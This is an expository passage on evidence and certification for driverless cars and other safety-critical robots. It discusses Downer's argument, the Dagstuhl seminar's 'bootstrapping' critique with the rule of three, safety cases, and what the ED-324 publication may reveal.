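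Downer's argument also predicts much of the pattern. A car fleet quickly gains experience with many similar vehicles, and a single crash usually kills few people. Nuclear operators have neither advantage. Before the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world had only about 400 working reactors, and they differed so much that operators often learned little about one from running another. Robots built for particular nuclear sites have the same problem on a smaller scale. But regulators did not hold back the first driverless cars until the evidence was good enough, because the federal rules didn't require them to make that judgement.

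The companies gathered much of the evidence on public roads. Participants in the Dagstuhl seminar discussed a practice they called bootstrapping, which some of them had seen in industry. A company drives a certain distance with a safety driver and without a crash, takes this as evidence that the car can cover a similar distance safely, then extends the record without the driver. By the rule of three, a million miles without a crash shows only that the crash rate is below about one in 333,000 miles, and the safety driver may have prevented some crashes. The company may also be tempted to exclude a crash from the count because it was rare, because another driver caused it, or because the next software version has fixed the fault.

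The seminar participants disagreed about whether it was responsible to remove the safety driver while the company was still effectively testing. One proposed improvement was to start from a strong safety case, which gives reasons to expect a low crash rate before the first mile, and to update that expectation as the cars drive. This makes better use of limited experience, but other road users still bear some of the risk of gaining it. Military pilots had taken much of that risk for electronic flight controls and composites before airlines adopted them.

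The publication of ED-324 should help distinguish between the explanations. If approvals at levels C and D rise soon afterwards, the lack of an agreed process was probably holding back products that developers could already justify. If few companies apply, demand was weaker than it seemed. If many apply and fail for lack of evidence, that will support the technical explanation. Judging whether the caution was justified will take longer, because it depends on how the approved functions perform in service and how many people were hurt while approval was delayed, doing work that a robot could have done.
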